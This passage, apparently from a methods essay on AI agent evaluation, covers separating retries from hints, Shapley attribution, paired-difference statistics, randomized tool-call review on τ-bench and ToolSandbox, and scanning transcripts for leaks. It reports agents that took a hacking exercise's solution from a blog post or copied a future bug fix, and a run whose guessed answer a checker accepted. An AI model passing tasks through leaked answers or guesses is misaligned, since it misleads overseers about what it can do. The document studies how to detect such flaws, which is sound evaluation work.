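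For research problems, rating hints on a five-point scale is more useful than asking yes or no whether they reveal part of the solution, because almost any good hint does. The rater should see the full solution and judge how much of the difficult part remains after the hint. The evaluator can then report results separately for weak and strong hints. If most of the additional tasks solved in the hint arm had strong hints, rated 4 or 5, the results mainly show that the agent can carry out a plan someone else supplied.

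### What each message added

The simplest calculation is to subtract each arm's score from the next arm's. The extra attempt added 12 tasks, the verdict and the old work added 2, the generic advice added 1, and the diagnostic feedback and the hint added 13 each. On these figures, the extra attempt accounts for 29% of the total rise from 30 to 71, and the task-specific information in the diagnostic feedback and the hint accounts for 63%.

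Those shares depend on the order of the steps. The hint gets credit only for what it adds once the agent has the diagnosis. Suppose the evaluator adds an arm with the hint but not the diagnosis, and the agent solves 65 tasks in total.

| | Without diagnosis | With diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Without hint | 45 | 58 |
| With hint | 65 | 71 |

The diagnosis and the hint each add 13 tasks if the diagnosis comes first. If the hint comes first, it adds 20 and the diagnosis adds 6. The total is 26 in both orders, but the split changes because either kind of help is enough for some tasks.

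One remedy is to average over all possible orders. Economists call the result the *Shapley value*, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends it for the same problem in bank forecasting. In this example, the hint's share of the credit is 16.5 tasks and the diagnosis's share is 9.5.

The averages are fair but can take many runs, since they need a result for every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) measured all 32 combinations of five scaffold components and found that the components often interfered with one another. Some combinations also make no sense here, because an agent can't use a hint without another attempt, and an error message already implies that the last attempt failed.

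The purpose of the test can determine the order without averaging. If users will always see error messages, the relevant value of the hint is the 13 tasks it adds on top of those messages. The average of 16.5 then doesn't match any situation a user will be in.

### Wins, losses and chance

Because every arm contains the same tasks, the evaluator can compare results task by task. Suppose the hint arm solves 20 tasks that the diagnostic arm fails, and fails 7 that the diagnostic arm solves. With w wins, l losses and n tasks in total, the gain and its standard error are

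gain = (w − l) / n

standard error = √(w + l − (w − l)²/n) / n

For 20 wins and 7 losses in 100 tasks, the gain is 13 points, with a standard error of about 5 and a 95% interval from about 3 to 23. Treating the arms as separate groups of 100 tasks would widen the interval to between about 0 and 26. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired differences for this reason. It also gives a correction for related tasks, since ten bugs in one program provide less evidence than ten bugs in ten programs.

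If the verdict arm's two-point lead over the fresh retry comes from 8 wins and 6 losses, the interval runs from about −5 to 9 points, so the verdict may have helped, done nothing or done harm. Narrowing the interval to two points on either side would take about 1,340 tasks with the same rates of wins and losses.

*McNemar's test* uses only the tasks on which the arms disagree. If neither arm were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 7 would then occur about 1.9% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 6 about 79% of the time. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found this version, the exact test, too cautious and recommends a slightly adjusted one, which gives 1.3% for the 20 to 7 split.

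With five arms, a striking result is also more likely to occur by chance. The commonly used Holm correction multiplies the smallest of four such probabilities by four. If the hint's 1.9% were the smallest, it would become 7.7%, above the usual 5% threshold. An evaluator who mainly cares about the hint should name that comparison in writing before the runs begin. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) did this for 28 of its 40 comparisons and labelled the others exploratory.

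The same paper shows how many wins and losses can appear by chance. Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice, with the same prompt. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 items. If the two runs were compared as separate arms, they would show four wins and three losses. Running one arm twice measures this noise, and repeating every arm several times and averaging by task reduces it.

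### Deciding at random within a run

Copying runs works poorly when help can arrive at dozens of points, or when the agent is using a live service that nobody can restore. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid copying by randomizing at every point where help is possible. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the software either runs it directly or sends it to a reviewer first, with equal probability. Because the choice is random, the reviewed and unreviewed calls have similar histories on average.

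They call the effect of a single intervention a *blip*. Let h be everything that has happened in the run so far, and Y the final result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

blip(h) = E[Y with help now | h] − E[Y without help now | h]

where E means the average over many runs. The definition also has to fix what happens later, because reviewing a call now matters less if another review would catch the mistake anyway. Sawarni and colleagues calculate one version in which later reviews remain random and another with no later reviews.

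The second quantity is the *policy gain*, the effect of following a rule for a whole run, such as "review every order cancellation":

policy gain = E[Y under the rule] − E[Y with no help at all]

The blips usually don't add up to the policy gain, because an early review may prevent a later mistake or change how many calls the agent makes.

The first version of the blip is easier to trust because its estimate is unbiased even if the statistical model used to reduce noise is wrong. This holds because the evaluator knows the probability of each review. Estimating the other version and the policy gain requires a correct model of how a review's effect varies with the agent's history.

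In τ-bench Retail, agents handle orders for simulated customers. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, saw the conversation and the shop's rules but couldn't search the database. It could approve a tool call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. For an agent using the small GPT-5 nano model, reviews raised the success rate for both lookups and changes to records. The benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average but helped when the agent retrieved account details.

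Sawarni and colleagues also checked their policy estimates by running each of nine rules 456 times with GPT-5 nano. The estimates and the direct runs both showed a gain from every rule, and the direct result fell inside the statistical model's 95% interval for eight of the nine. This supports the statistical model on this benchmark, though the model may fit other agents less well.

The second benchmark, ToolSandbox, simulates a phone and gives partial credit. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation calls raised its score by 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Reviewing only the calls that build a timestamp from a date and time raised it by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. But the study examined 49 overlapping groups of calls without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, about one of the 49 intervals would be expected to lie entirely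 above zero. The timestamp result is worth testing in a separate trial, as the paper suggests.

These experiments measure the overall value of a capable reviewer, so they don't isolate the value of a hint. The reviewer's messages range from approvals, which give the agent almost no information, to replacement calls, which supply part of the solution. To separate the effects of different kinds of message, the software could choose at random among a neutral message, a verdict, a diagnosis and a hint at each point. This would take many more runs, because each kind of message would be used only a quarter of the time.

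### Checking the transcripts for other help

Even a well-designed test can leak information. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that found the solution to a hacking exercise in a blog post or copied a bug fix from a project's later history. If this happens more often in one arm of the test, the leak will look like an effect of the message. The log should therefore include the agent's actions, everything it received, including the tools' replies, and the grader's instructions and decision.

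A leak can also come from the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a major bug in a τ-bench scaffold, which the project found through automated log analysis only after finishing the runs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) says the bug leaked data to the agent.

Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that look for leaked answers, prompts that reveal too much, broken tools and tasks that an agent can pass by guessing. Human graders scored each problem from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a violation that changes whether the agent passes). The scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks but missed others, and their accuracy varied between benchmarks.

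A few clean transcripts are weak evidence that violations are rare. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a violation and a human reader notices 80% of them. The reader then has a 4% chance of finding a violation in any given transcript, and would need about 75 clean transcripts to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5%. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 120 for a scanner that catches only half of violations.

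The five-arm example has 350 second attempts, few enough to scan them all. People should then read the attempts at tasks that the agent solved in one arm and failed in another, since those determine the result. They should check that the agent received the right message and no other help, and that it used the message. The UK AI Security Institute also looked for very short runs in its hacking exercises, because a solution after a single message would suggest a lucky guess or a broken grader.

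Some answers that the checker accepts are guesses and deserve less credit. One task in Luan and colleagues' study asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. None of the runs could get the weather records. The runs using the two methods with feedback reported that they couldn't determine the answer, and they got no credit. The plain restart run answered 30%, admitting that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the checker accepted it.

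If the evaluator finds a leak or a broken task, the fairest remedy is to remove that task from every arm. Removing only the affected run would break the pairing and let the evaluator choose which results to keep.

### What to disclose

Google DeepMind's interaction cards show that a record of messages can fit in a short table. To separate retries from hints, readers also need to know what the writers knew and how much the agent was allowed to try. A complete report would include:

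- every message the agent received after starting the task, word for word, and the rule or decision that triggered it
- who or what wrote each message, and whether they wrote it before or after seeing the agent's work
- what the writer knew at the time, such as the test results, the marking criteria or the solution
- the number of attempts at every task, including failed, restarted and abandoned ones
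- the limits on tokens, time and money, the amount actually used, and the rule for stopping
- who or what selected the reported answer, how many candidates there were, and whether the selector could see the answer key
- the result for each task in each arm, so that others can count the wins and losses

Published papers often omit much simpler facts. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on how much they disclosed in five areas, including the scaffold, the model's settings and the cost. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four older kinds of test. None of the eight disclosed the cost of its runs. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so another auditor might reach somewhat different figures. The paper's checklist covers the system prompt, the stopping rule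 and how results from several attempts were combined, but not messages sent after a failure.
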